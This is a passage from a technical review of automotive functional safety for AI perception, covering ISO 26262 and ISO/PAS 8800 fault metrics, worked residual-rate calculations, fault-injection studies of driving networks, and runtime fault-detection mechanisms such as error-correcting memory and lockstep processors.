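| C | At least 97% | At least 80% | Below 100 FIT |
| D | At least 99% | At least 90% | Below 10 FIT |

The standard only recommends the ASIL B values and the ASIL C value for the latent fault metric. Developers may also derive a target rate from a comparable, well-trusted design, or assess each dangerous fault separately instead of calculating one overall rate.

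None of these targets limits model errors. A detector that misses 3% of pedestrians could run on hardware that meets every ASIL D target.

### A residual-rate calculation

All the inputs in this example are assumptions. The car stores its detector's weights in 400 megabits of memory, enough for 12.5 million 32-bit weights. Bits flip at 100 FIT per megabit, 1% of the flips are harmful, and the safety mechanisms have a diagnostic coverage of 99%.

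1. The memory has 400 × 100 = 40,000 FIT of bit flips, or one flip per car every 25,000 hours.
2. If 1% of them are harmful, 400 FIT can violate the safety goal.
3. With 99% coverage, 1% of those remain uncontrolled, which leaves 4 FIT.

A rate of 4 FIT is one event in 250 million hours. If a million cars each drove one hour a day, the fleet would have about 1.5 such events a year.

The result is below the ASIL D target of 10 FIT, but the target applies to all the hardware that contributes to the safety goal. The weights alone take up 40% of it, which leaves 6 FIT for the camera, the data link, the processors, the power supply and everything else that can cause the same hazard.

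The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Residual rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4 FIT |
| Memory of 800 megabits | 8 FIT |
| 200 FIT per megabit | 8 FIT |
| 1.5% of flips harmful | 6 FIT |
| 4.2% of flips harmful | 16.8 FIT |
| 99.9% coverage | 0.4 FIT |
| 98% coverage | 8 FIT |
| 90% coverage | 40 FIT |

Diagnostic coverage affects the residual failure rate most. A fall in coverage from 99% to 98% doubles the share of harmful bit flips that go undetected, from 1% to 2%, which has the same effect as doubling the memory. Below 97.5%, undetected flips in the weights alone exceed the whole ASIL D allowance.

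A coverage figure also applies only to particular faults. If 2% of the harmful events flip more bits than error-correcting memory can detect, and no other mechanism catches them, coverage cannot exceed 98%. The mechanism must also act before the fault can cause harm, so an hourly check offers little protection during emergency braking, even if it finds every corrupted weight.

The harmful share is the next most important assumption. The values of 1.5% and 4.2% in the table come from Qutub and colleagues, who found that these shares of weight flips silently changed the detections. Not every changed detection endangers somebody, so the true share may be lower. But engineers need fault-injection tests of the actual network to justify 1%, and they should repeat the tests after retraining because the new weights may be more sensitive.

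The same example shows why ISO 26262 uses more than one measure. Without any protection, the memory would have 400 FIT of single-point faults, 40 times the ASIL D allowance. Its single-point fault metric would still be

1 − 400 / 40,000 = 99%,

which just meets the ASIL D target. The reason is that harmless flips count towards the total, so a large number of them improves the percentage.

Latent faults create the opposite problem. Suppose faults with a combined rate of 50 FIT can disable the error correction, and no test checks for them during the car's 5,500 hours of operation. The correction is then out of order for about 0.014% of the time on average. All 400 FIT of harmful flips go uncorrected during that time, but this adds only 0.06 FIT to the hourly rate. An engineer who looked only at that rate would see little reason to test the circuit. The latent fault metric for the circuit alone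 would be 0%, which shows that the test is missing.

The calculation also leaves out processors with hidden manufacturing defects. Mitra and colleagues' figures for Google's data centres are one affected processor in 1,000, each giving one wrong output per 1,200 hours. At those rates, the average over all chips would be about 830 FIT. If 1% of the wrong outputs were harmful, they would add 8 FIT before any further check in the vehicle. Cars may have much better chips, but the example shows that an omitted cause can add more than the 4 FIT from a careful memory calculation.

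### Causes and errors in ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800 describes how errors arise in an AI system. According to ISO's contents list, the clause's three parts cover a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety.

In the chain described earlier, a triggering condition activates either a fault or a functional insufficiency. A corrupted weight also fits this chain, and its triggering condition is any image that the network needs the weight to process.

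The root causes fall into three groups. In a presentation from the drafting stage, Simkin (2021) listed them as functional insufficiencies, "classic" systematic faults and random hardware faults. "Classic" apparently separates ordinary design mistakes from weaknesses that arise through training. The published scope similarly refers to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors (ISO, 2024).

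In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a set of slides for engineers, Mickle and Nelson (2025) further divide the functional insufficiencies of AI models into those that stem from data, design or requirements. The table illustrates these with examples from the pedestrian detector.

| Root cause | Example | Where engineers argue that the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Too few pictures of people in dark coats | ISO/PAS 8800 |
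| Design of the model | Network too small to recognise distant people | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Requirements | Nobody specified detection of wheelchair users | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Classic systematic fault | Post-processing software swaps two class numbers | ISO 26262 |
| Random hardware fault | Flipped bit in a weight | ISO 26262 |

Developers must meet the requirements of ISO 26262 to argue that the risk from random hardware faults and classic systematic faults is acceptable. The right-hand column follows from this rule, which Hawkins (2025) restates in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide published by the British standards body BSI. The guide's worked example, a traffic-sign detector, assumes that these requirements have been met elsewhere.

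An August 2024 ISO draft listed Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262, which cover systems, software and supporting processes, as the parts that the new document tailors or extends. The draft did not list Part 5, which contains the hardware targets. The published version refers to the whole series, but none of the public accounts mentions new hardware targets for AI.

In practice, the chip supplier and the machine-learning team have to work together to meet the rule, because the residual rate of 4 FIT depends on both how often bits flip and which flips would make the model miss a pedestrian. The supplier knows the flip rate but not which flips have that effect. The machine-learning team can test for the effect but may not know how the chip fails.

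Public accounts give little detail on how errors are classified by safety impact. Hawkins mentions a requirement to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors" of individual components. The term probably means errors that can lead the AI system to violate a safety requirement. If so, it would cover an empty list of boxes for 20 frames but not a slightly lower confidence score.

ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety, according to Mickle and Nelson, as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors "caused by faults and functional insufficiencies". A runtime error in the detector is therefore an AI error under ISO/PAS 8800, even though the argument about its cause falls under ISO 26262.

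According to Hawkins, developers must identify the differences between the computer on which they developed the model and the one in the vehicle, and evaluate how these differences could affect safety. The requirement covers accuracy lost by compressing the model.

### Measures during operation

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the period after the AI system enters service. ISO's contents list includes technical safety measures in the vehicle, guidance against misuse, field data collection, evaluation of new risks and regular review of the safety argument. According to Abbaspour and colleagues' summary, the manufacturer must monitor the AI system through defined processes, have a way to respond to unacceptable risks, and obtain new approval for any modified AI system before returning it to operation.

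Suppose detectors in several cars return no bounding boxes until the driver restarts the car. Engineers find the pattern in field data and confirm with a reference run that the intact network works. If they fix the problem by reloading the weights every minute, they change the software around the model, and ISO 26262 governs that change. If they instead retrain the network to make it less sensitive to bit flips, the modified AI system needs new approval.

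Abbaspour and colleagues also give example requirements for operation, using a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The function uses satellite positioning, a camera and a radar to check that the car is on a suitable road. If one of these provides no valid data for more than 200 ms, the software must give it less weight. If the combined confidence then stays below 0.75 for more than 100 ms, the car must limit its speed and alert the driver. The numbers only illustrate the method. In the example car, a 200 ms gap would mean four missing frames.

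### Criticisms and replies

**Components with no ASIL can still cause harm.** Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that a component rated QM can still need further safety analysis. In their example, the hands-off function activates by mistake on an ordinary road near a motorway. They rate the event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which add up to 6 and give a QM rating. But a car that leaves its lane there can severely injure people. ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero.

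One could argue that this is a criticism of how companies use the standards, since QM concerns malfunctions and ISO 21448 already requires the extra assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues would largely agree, since they call for applying all the standards together. Their case also concerns a learning problem, not a runtime fault.

The rating matters for runtime faults because ISO 26262 sets no hardware targets for a component rated QM (quality management). If engineers later use the component's output for a more critical function, they must repeat the rating. For example, a camera network that only warns the driver may have a low rating, but it must be rated again if it will also trigger full braking.

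The two industry papers disagree about how far safety can rely on the driver. Werling and colleagues consider the existing standards adequate for driver assistance, because simple limits can prevent the actions that would overwhelm a driver. In lane keeping, a limiter that must meet ASIL D prevents violent steering. The driver can correct a gentle drift, so one such failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that drivers with their hands off the wheel may not know that the system is operating in the wrong place. Both positions depend on the function, since a limit on steering force leaves the driver time to react, but a limit on braking force would also weaken a justified emergency stop.

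**Engineers must first divide the vehicle's acceptable risk among its components.** Werling and colleagues argue that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the AI component already has a target, such as a maximum error rate. They say that no standard explains how to derive that target from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle in automated driving at level 3 and above, where the driver need not watch the road. Nolte and colleagues similarly criticize ISO/PAS 8800 for requiring engineers to trace AI requirements back to the vehicle without giving a specific method.

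The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 places hazard and risk analysis outside the document's scope and leaves it to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083. It also says that the document lacks detailed universal requirements because AI applications are too varied.

A target from Mickle and Nelson's slides shows how difficult the division is. The detector should miss a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames less than once in a million hours. At 20 frames per second, an hour contains 72,000 frames. If a pedestrian were always nearby and misses were independent, the permitted miss rate per frame, p, would follow from

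72,000 × p² < 10⁻⁶,

which gives p < 0.0004%. Misses in successive frames usually have the same cause, so the real limit would be stricter still. No camera network could plausibly meet it alone, which means that engineers must assign part of the task to other sensors.

Werling and colleagues show how redundancy makes such a target easier to test. In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian and the car fails to brake is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing only whether the car stops would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

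A runtime fault can invalidate the assumption of independence. If all three sensors send their data to one computer, and it stalls in one of every 10,000 encounters, the failure probability rises to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the calculated value. The 1,000 test encounters would probably not reveal this fault. The framework is a good answer to the criticism, but it needs a separate analysis of shared hardware and software.

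Targets for perception and hardware can also differ greatly. Abbaspour and colleagues use one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of an acceptable rate under ISO 21448. At a steady 50 km/h, this equals 50,000 FIT, or 5,000 times the ASIL D hardware target. The comparison is rough because an undesired event may be less serious than a violated safety goal. Still, it suggests a company could spend heavily on removing the last few FIT from its memory while a much larger risk remains in the trained model.

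**Late results receive too little attention in the standards.** *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument against delayed steering in vehicles that use large language models, and concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for these models. The criticism applies less to the pedestrian detector, whose network has a nearly constant workload. ISO 26262 already treats a missed deadline as a malfunction if a fault caused it.

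### Status in December 2026

The second edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and Abbaspour and colleagues still use it in their 2026 paper. ISO has been preparing a third edition, but until it replaces the second, the hardware targets given above remain the reference for faults in operation.

The current edition of ISO/PAS 8800 dates from 2024, and ISO plans to replace it with a series of full International Standards under the same number. ISO registered the first part of the series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, on definitions and concepts, as a new project (stage 20.00) on 7 October 2026. The series will again address undesired vehicle behaviour due to AI errors, but a company developing a car now will probably have to finish it under the 2024 text.

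The technical specification **ISO/TS 5083** covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) dates it to 2025, and Mickle and Nelson say it replaces the 2020 technical report ISO/TR 4804. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. An automated system must respond to its own faults, either by continuing with reduced performance or by reaching a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state).

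ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report, gives guidance on AI in safety functions for all industries, including ways to build in redundancy. It also sorts AI technologies by how well existing safety standards fit them. In an April 2025 presentation, Mickle and Nelson said they expected ISO/IEC TS 22440 to replace it. Carmakers can treat both as background, since ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's general framework to road vehicles.

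**United Nations regulations** are binding where countries apply them to vehicle approval. Three are relevant to faults in operation:

- UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars, including braking for pedestrians. The system must check itself continually and warn the driver promptly of any failure that it can detect electrically. A dead camera clearly qualifies, but a corrupted weight may not produce any electrical sign.
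- UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping. The system must detect its own failures and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must bring the car to a stop, and it may begin to do so immediately after a severe failure. A recorder on board must log severe failures.
- UN experts have also drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft includes a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on problems in service.

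Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on new car types since July 2024 and on all newly registered cars since July 2026. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires the vehicles to respond to failures by reaching a minimal risk condition, and it requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant events in service.

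The EU's AI Act requires in general terms that high-risk AI systems withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example through redundancy. The Act does not apply directly to most AI in approved vehicles, but the EU must take its requirements into account when adopting further vehicle rules. Nolte and colleagues criticise the Act's definition of an AI system as so broad that it could include any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules. If later vehicle rules adopt that definition, they may also cover the filter for overlapping boxes, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to ISO 26262.

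## Measuring the effect of faults by injecting them

The residual-rate calculation above assumed that 1% of bit flips in the detector's weights are harmful. Engineers can instead measure this share by fault injection, in which they introduce faults during a test and record the effect. The measured share depends heavily on which faults they inject, where and when, so it means little without those details.

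### Planning the tests

For the example car, engineers have to choose:

1. **The fault model**, meaning the exact change they make. It could be one flipped bit in a weight, two flipped bits in the same memory word or a frozen camera image.
2. **The place and moment.** A flip can hit any layer of the network, and it can occur on an empty road or when a pedestrian is 20 m ahead.
3. **The level**, from single logic gates in the chip up to the finished list of objects.
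4. **The driving scenarios**, such as an adult crossing at dusk or a child who steps out from behind a parked van.
5. **The measure of harm**, which may be a changed list of boxes, a smaller distance to the pedestrian or the speed of a collision.

Fault-injection experiments run each scenario without a fault as a reference, repeat it with one fault, compare the two runs and restore the system before injecting the next fault. One reference run is not enough if the simulator includes random variation. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the car left its lane in 1% of fault-free drives. Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 fault-free drives for comparison because their simulated sensors made random errors.

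For sensor faults, the fault model also includes how long the fault lasts. The open-source toolkit by Possenti and colleagues injects faults in bursts of consecutive frames, at four levels of severity from mild to extreme. It leaves a chosen number of frames undamaged at the start and end of each recording, so a tester can see whether the detector recovers.

### What each level gains and costs

| Level | What the tester changes | Main advantage | Main drawback |
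|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | A real chip in a neutron beam | Real faults in real hardware | Needs a special facility, and the tester cannot choose the fault |
| Gates | One point in a simulated circuit | Includes faults in the control logic | Needs the chip's design and enormous computing time |
| Instructions | A register value while software runs on the chip | Reaches tracking, planning and control software too | Needs the target chip, and misses many faults in the control logic |
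| Network values | A weight or an intermediate result | Fast, and possible before the chip exists | The tester must assume a pattern of errors |
| Module outputs | The list of detected objects | Covers errors from any cause, with any detector | Gives no information on how often the error occurs |

Fault-injection experiments vary widely in how long they take. Tung and colleagues needed millions of simulator hours for their gate-level study. Bires and colleagues changed network values instead, and made 34,934 injections into a small image classifier in 28 minutes on a data-centre GPU, or one every 0.05 seconds.

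Simulating the driving scenario can take longer than injecting the fault. *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents TIARA, a method that tests faults on still images, then tests the worst of them in a closed-loop driving simulation, where the car's movement changes what the camera records next. Each fault took about a third of a second to test on still images but 13.3 seconds in the simulation. Simulating each of the network's 7.94 million possible faults in all nine scenarios would have taken about 264,000 hours, or 30 years. TIARA needed about 6,650 hours, nearly all of them for the still images.

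Hardware-in-the-loop tests are slower still. The driving software runs on a real embedded computer while a simulator supplies the camera images, so every drive takes place in real time. On Yuan and Kurdahi's test bench, one run takes 12 minutes, including two minutes of preparation.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose that an unknown share p of all faults is harmful and that engineers inject n faults chosen at random. To estimate p to within a margin E at 95% confidence, they need about

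n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E².

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. Using that value and a margin of one percentage point gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 9,604 runs, which is enough whatever the true share is. At 12 minutes per run, one bench would take 80 days to complete them.

| Share of harmful faults | Margin | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | ± 5 points | 385 |
| Unknown | ± 1 point | 9,604 |
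| About 1% | ± 1 point | 381 |
| About 1% | ± 0.1 points | 38,032 |

The third row requires few runs, but its result would be nearly useless because it would only show that the harmful share is between 0% and 2%. Estimating a small share requires a small margin of error, which raises the number of runs again. As long as the total number of possible faults is much larger than the sample, it hardly affects the number of runs needed.

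Often none of the n injection runs ends in harm. If p is the share of faults that are harmful, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. Engineers who see no harmful outcome in 300 random injections can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the value used in the residual-rate calculation. If one run is harmful, the upper limit on p rises to about 4.7/n, and they need 474 runs to show that p is below 1%.

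Both formulas require independent, random samples. Testing a single flipped bit on ten thousand frames from one drive may measure the effect of that flip precisely, but it provides only one sample of the possible flips.

### Why random tests miss rare harmful faults

The detector in the earlier calculation has 400 million bits of weights. Suppose flipping any one of 400 of these bits, or one in a million, would make the car miss a pedestrian. Injecting 9,604 random flips has less than a 1% chance of hitting any of them. For a 95% chance, engineers need three million flips, which at 13.3 seconds each would take 15 months of computing.

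The effect of a flip also depends on when it occurs. A flip in an intermediate result lasts one frame. In a one-minute drive of 1,200 frames, the pedestrian may be relevant in only 40, so 29 of every 30 such flips occur when they cannot cause harm.

If only one bit flip in a million is harmful, a random sample that misses the harmful bits still gives a good estimate of the hardware failure rate, because at the assumed 40,000 FIT of bit flips the harmful ones add only 0.04 FIT. But engineers cannot use that sample to learn which weights most need protection or how badly the car can behave.

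Better sampling can reduce the number of runs. Bires and colleagues had found that flipping the same bit is harmless for some activation values and damaging for others, and their method, TreeFI, uses this difference. For each layer and bit position, it sorts the stored values into ranges in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. From the size of that change it calculates a risk score r between 0 and 1, without running the network. The number of injections in a range is then proportional to

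W × √(r(1 − r)),

where W is the share of the layer's values in that range. Common ranges receive more injections, and so do ranges where the outcome is hard to predict. To obtain the overall failure rate, the software multiplies the measured rate in each range by W and adds the results.

Suppose, as an idealised example, that a bit flip is always harmless in 98% of a layer's values and changes the result half the time in the other 2%, so the overall failure rate is 1%. Estimating that rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 random injections. If engineers already know which 98% are harmless, they can get the same precision from 96 injections into the other 2%.

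Bires and colleagues tested every single-bit fault in the activations of a small classifier, 9.4 million in total, to obtain the true failure rates. An earlier sampling method needed 740,354 injections and TreeFI needed 34,934, and both estimated the rates to within the target margin of one percentage point. For weights, TreeFI reduced the number of injections by a smaller factor, 6 to 18, because weights vary less than activations. Poorly chosen settings can make the estimate inaccurate, and 28 of the 88 combinations tested exceeded the margin for at least one layer and bit. The method also does not account for the driving situation, and a one-point margin is far too coarse to measure a failure rate of one in a million.

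### What corrupted weights do to a car

Hegde and colleagues tested YOLOP, a network that detects objects, lane lines and drivable road in a single pass. They flipped the most significant bit of every weight in turn and ran the network on three still images per scenario. The largest error in the estimated lane centre was 4 cm on a straight road, 50 cm in a bend and 1.3 m when another car cut in and hid the lane markings.

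For each scenario, they then ran a simulated lane-centring system for 23 seconds with each of the 1,000 most damaging flips. The scenarios combined the three road situations with daylight, night and rain. The percentages in the table are the share of these flips that raised the car's sideways acceleration to more than 1.5 times its fault-free value.

| Conditions | Straight road | Bend | Car cutting in | Lane departures |
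|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1.2% | 6.5% | 44.4% | 2 |
| Night | 2.0% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 3 |
| Rain | 7.6% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 9 |

The high percentages overstate how serious the faults were. When a car cut in by day, the fault-free acceleration was only 0.06 m/s², so an acceleration of 0.09 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice, already counted as critical. Between 0.2% and 4% of the flips pushed the acceleration above the level at which passengers start to feel discomfort.

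Hegde and colleagues report that the control software masked 99.1% to 99.8% of the faults, which corresponds to 2 to 9 lane departures per 1,000 drives. But each kind of weather had 3,000 drives, and the counts of 2 to 9 appear to cover all of them. If so, only 0.07% to 0.3% of drives had a lane departure. Neither range applies to weight flips in general, because the drives used only the flips that had done the most damage on still images.

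The researchers also checked 200 flips that had little effect on still images and 200 that had none, and the car drove almost normally with all of them. This supports the two-step method but is not conclusive. Even if the 400 flips were a random sample, up to 0.75% of the 7.94 million flips, or about 60,000, could still be harmful (with no harmful cases in 400, the 95% upper limit is about 3/400).

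The study of openpilot by Zhao and colleagues shows how far average and worst cases can differ. The simulated car started 50 m behind another vehicle at 35 mph (56 km/h). In the four scenarios, the road curved, the other vehicle slowed down or stopped, or a third vehicle cut in. Each fault flipped two bits in the network's weights, out of more than 53 billion possible combinations. The table compares 400 drives with random flips to 400 drives with flips that a search had selected for their effect on the planned path.

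| Flips | Moment | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Frontal collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected | Vulnerable | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random flips barely affected how the car drove. No collisions in 400 independent drives would put the collision rate below 0.75%, but some of these drives were not independent, so the real upper limit is higher. The random flips also changed only sign bits, so the drives did not test the enormous values that flipping an exponent bit can produce.

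With selected bit flips, most drives ended in a collision. The timing of the flips mattered less than the choice of bits, partly because the "random" moments already fell in a part of the drive when the car was fast and close to other traffic. The first dangerous situation arose after 3.6 seconds on average for flips at vulnerable moments, compared with 6.5 seconds for flips at random ones. Faults that affected steering led to danger soonest. For one group the average was 1.3 seconds, which leaves a supervising driver very little time to react.

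These collision rates show that openpilot's other software could not reliably contain its network's worst errors. They are not accident probabilities, because a random fault would almost never affect such a pair of bits.

### Faults outside the network's weights

Yuan and Kurdahi used a test bench that can delay camera frames, shift the assumed position of a camera and flip bits in processor registers. They injected one, three or five register flips into the perception, planning or control software. Control faults reduced the car's success most and perception faults least. Overtaking was especially sensitive to planning faults, and sharp turns to control faults.

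This ranking is plausible because planning and control can still correct a perception error, whereas only the next command can correct a wrong steering command. Perception still needs considerable protection, since lost camera frames alone spoiled many overtaking attempts on the same test bench.

Yuan and Kurdahi's main contribution is FaultGene, a language model that writes the test scenarios. They estimate that it cuts preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to 10 minutes. For 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault, the total time falls only from 440 to 203 hours because the drives take as long as before. With 10% of frames lost, overtaking succeeded in 62% of the generated tests and 55% of the hand-made ones. The generated tests therefore seem suitable for finding weak points, but less so for measuring failure rates.

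Nascimento and colleagues change the list of objects that perception passes to the control software, regardless of what would cause such errors. They call the errors hallucinations in their framework, which was first posted in 2025. In their simulation, a car had to cross a street through gaps between five vehicles travelling at up to 54 km/h. About 1% of the fault-free drives ended in a collision. In 9,661 drives with injected errors, the odds of a collision were 3.1 times as high.

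| Injected error | Odds of collision, relative to fault-free drives |
|---|---|
| Vehicle missing from the list | 5.2 |
| Blind region 40° to 60° wide | 4.9 |
| Directions wrong by 5° to 25° | 2.5 |
| Nonexistent vehicle | 2.2 |
| Late information | 1.8 |
| Distances wrong by up to 100% | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The effect of a fault depended strongly on details of the scene. A direction error of 25° to the right raised the odds of a collision sevenfold, while the same error to the left had no significant effect. Adding or removing the third vehicle in the row made collisions rarer. A delay of 0.29 seconds did not significantly change the odds, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled them.

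Injecting wrong distances reduced the smallest gap to another vehicle from 8.6 to 7.1 m without causing significantly more collisions, which Nascimento and colleagues interpret as a hidden loss of safety margin. However, the average gap shrank almost as much when the probability of injection was 1% (1.62 m) as when it was 50% (1.77 m). In half of the drives at 1%, the software decided only once, at the start, whether to inject an error, so nearly all of these drives contained no injected errors. Something other than the errors, such as a change in timing when the injection software was on, may therefore have caused much of the reduction.

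### Why detector results and vehicle results differ

A fault that causes a failure in a detector test may not cause a collision, because the test counts wrong boxes in each image, while a collision depends on several seconds of driving. Suppose a bit flip makes the example car's detector miss a pedestrian in one frame and report 300 false ones. The detector test would count this as a complete failure. But the tracker can bridge the one-frame gap, and if it requires an object to appear in three successive frames, it discards the false ones, so the car still brakes as it should.

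Suppose a corrupted weight places the lower edge of every box slightly too high, so that the car overestimates all distances by 10%. With the camera 1.4 m above the road, the edge is off by about 7% of an adult's height. The predicted box still overlaps the true one by 93%, far more than the 50% that detector tests commonly require, so every detection counts as correct. The car needs 12.1 m to stop. If it starts braking when the estimated distance is 12.1 m, the pedestrian is only 11 m away, and the car hits them at about 15 km/h. The tracker cannot correct the error because it is the same in every frame.

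Feedback control absorbs errors differently from tracking. In one drive reported by Hegde and colleagues, a corrupted weight suddenly raised the steering angle to 45 times its fault-free value. The car moved sideways for 2.4 seconds before the controller used new images to correct most of the deviation. The weight was still corrupted, but it apparently disturbed the lane estimate badly only in some frames.

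Such corrections need time and space. In a second test, Hegde and colleagues let the car drift towards the edge of its lane at 60 km/h, leaving an emergency system half a metre to steer it back. Two of the damaging flips made the system fail, and the car left the lane. Emergency braking has even less opportunity to recover. If a system such as SMIRK brakes fully for a nonexistent person, a correct image 50 ms later may allow it to release the brakes, but the braking may already have surprised the driver behind.

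Nascimento and colleagues measured how the duration of an error affects the odds of a collision. Errors that came and went raised the odds by a factor of 2.3, and lasting errors by a factor of 3.9. The real difference is probably larger, because not every drive used to test lasting errors contained one. The software injected them with a probability of 1% to 50%, so on average only 18% of those drives had an error.

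### Where the results stop applying

The fault models are simpler than real faults. TIARA and TreeFI flip one bit at a time, so the limits of single-bit tests described earlier apply to both. Zhao and colleagues use double flips, which error-correcting memory can detect but not repair. A car that responds to the memory's error signal would therefore not keep driving on the corrupted weights.

Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, tested patterns closer to those of processor faults. Munir's tool, FIERA, corrupts YOLOP's weights at a single point, along a row or column, or in patterns that extend through several channels. It mainly adds random noise instead of flipping bits. In 385 runs per pattern, row faults and the most scattered pattern ("shattered glass") did considerably more damage than single-point faults. Lane-line detection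 degraded most, while the confidence of object detections was more robust. Munir leaves driving tests to future work, so it is unknown how much of this damage a controller would compensate for.

Simulators leave out part of the vehicle. Hegde and colleagues repeated ten of their tests with the network on an embedded computer and the controller on a separate real-time machine. Each version produced two lane departures, and the average steering angle for damaging bit flips was 0.63 radians on the hardware and 0.53 in simulation. The agreement is encouraging, but ten cases are few. The faults were also still software changes to the weights, so the repeated tests checked the system's timing and connections more than the realism of the faults. The main lane-centring drives took place at only 12 km/h, and the researchers expect more failures at higher speeds.

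**Results may not transfer to another chip or model.** *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) points out that differences in memory and data flow between chips change how a fault spreads. A new model version can matter just as much. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of their work on a later version of openpilot with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. Selected bit flips still caused frontal collisions in 27.5% of drives, but no side collisions. The test covered only two scenarios and one kind of target behaviour, so it shows that the weakness persisted but not whether it grew or shrank.

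The same network can also respond differently to faults when it performs another task. In TIARA, bit flips in 19 of YOLOP's layers never affected the lane estimate. Some of these layers mainly serve object detection and recognizing drivable road, so a team that left them unprotected because of this result might leave its pedestrian detector vulnerable to faults. None of the four vehicle-level studies tested braking for pedestrians.

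## Detecting faults while the vehicle drives

Fault injection identifies the faults that could make the example car miss a pedestrian or brake when no one is there. On the road, safety mechanisms have to detect such faults without access to the correct answer. Some compare values exactly, for example the results of two copies of a calculation, and almost never raise a false alarm. Others check whether a value lies within normal limits, which covers more kinds of fault but sometimes rejects a correct result.

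| Fault | Mechanism | Earliest detection |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Error-correcting memory | When the chip next reads the weight |
| Wrong result in a processor | Duplicated processors | Within a few clock cycles |
| Wrong result in a matrix multiplication | Checksum on the product | At the end of the multiplication |
| Permanent damage to a chip | Self-test with a known input | At the next test |
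| Crashed or slow process | Watchdog or deadline check | When the time limit expires |
| Lost, repeated or corrupted message | Counter and checksum | When the next message arrives |
| Black or frozen image | Image quality check | In the same frame or the next |
| Outdated camera calibration | Comparison with another sensor | After one or more frames |
| Enormous value inside the network | Activation range supervision | In the same frame |

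### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each block of data. The chip calculates them when it writes the block, recalculates them when it reads the block, and compares the two sets. The pattern of differences, called the syndrome, is zero if nothing has changed. If one bit has flipped, the syndrome identifies it and the chip flips it back. The most common code can correct one flipped bit per block, and can detect two but not correct them.

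*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes the error-correcting code in current GPUs, which adds 16 check bits to every 256 data bits, an overhead of 6.25%. Sixteen check bits allow 65,536 syndromes, and the code uses 272 of them to identify single-bit flips, one for each data or check bit. If many bits flip at random, the syndrome matches one of these 272 by chance in about 0.4% of cases, and the chip changes the wrong bit without raising an alarm. In the other 99.6%, it reports an error.

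An alternative code can repair any group of eight neighbouring bits. It uses more syndromes for corrections, so the detection rate for larger errors falls to about 86.8%. For a car, the first code is usually better, because software can reload the weights only after a reported error.

Error-correcting memory does not check arithmetic. Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Global Clipper* that the multiply-and-add units in neural-network chips lack error correction. If such a unit produces a wrong activation, the memory stores it with matching check bits and later returns it as valid.

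### Duplicated processors

Two processor cores in lockstep execute the same instructions on the same data, while a separate circuit compares their outputs at every step. One core often runs a few clock cycles behind the other, so that a brief disturbance does not affect both in the same way. A mismatch shows that one core is wrong but not which one. With three cores, the circuit can take the majority result. According to *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's Orin chips for vehicles support lockstep, and Tesla's driving chip contains a complete second copy of its processing logic as a backup.

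Lockstep misses any error that both cores share. If both cores read the same corrupted weight or frozen image, or run code with the same programming mistake, they calculate the same wrong result.

Running a calculation twice on one processor detects most transient faults, but a permanent fault can corrupt both runs identically. The method needs no extra hardware, though it roughly doubles the computing time.

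### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which software can check by calculating the same sums in two ways. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose entries add up to 41 and 93 respectively.

The second way starts with the row sums of B, which are 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these gives

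1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

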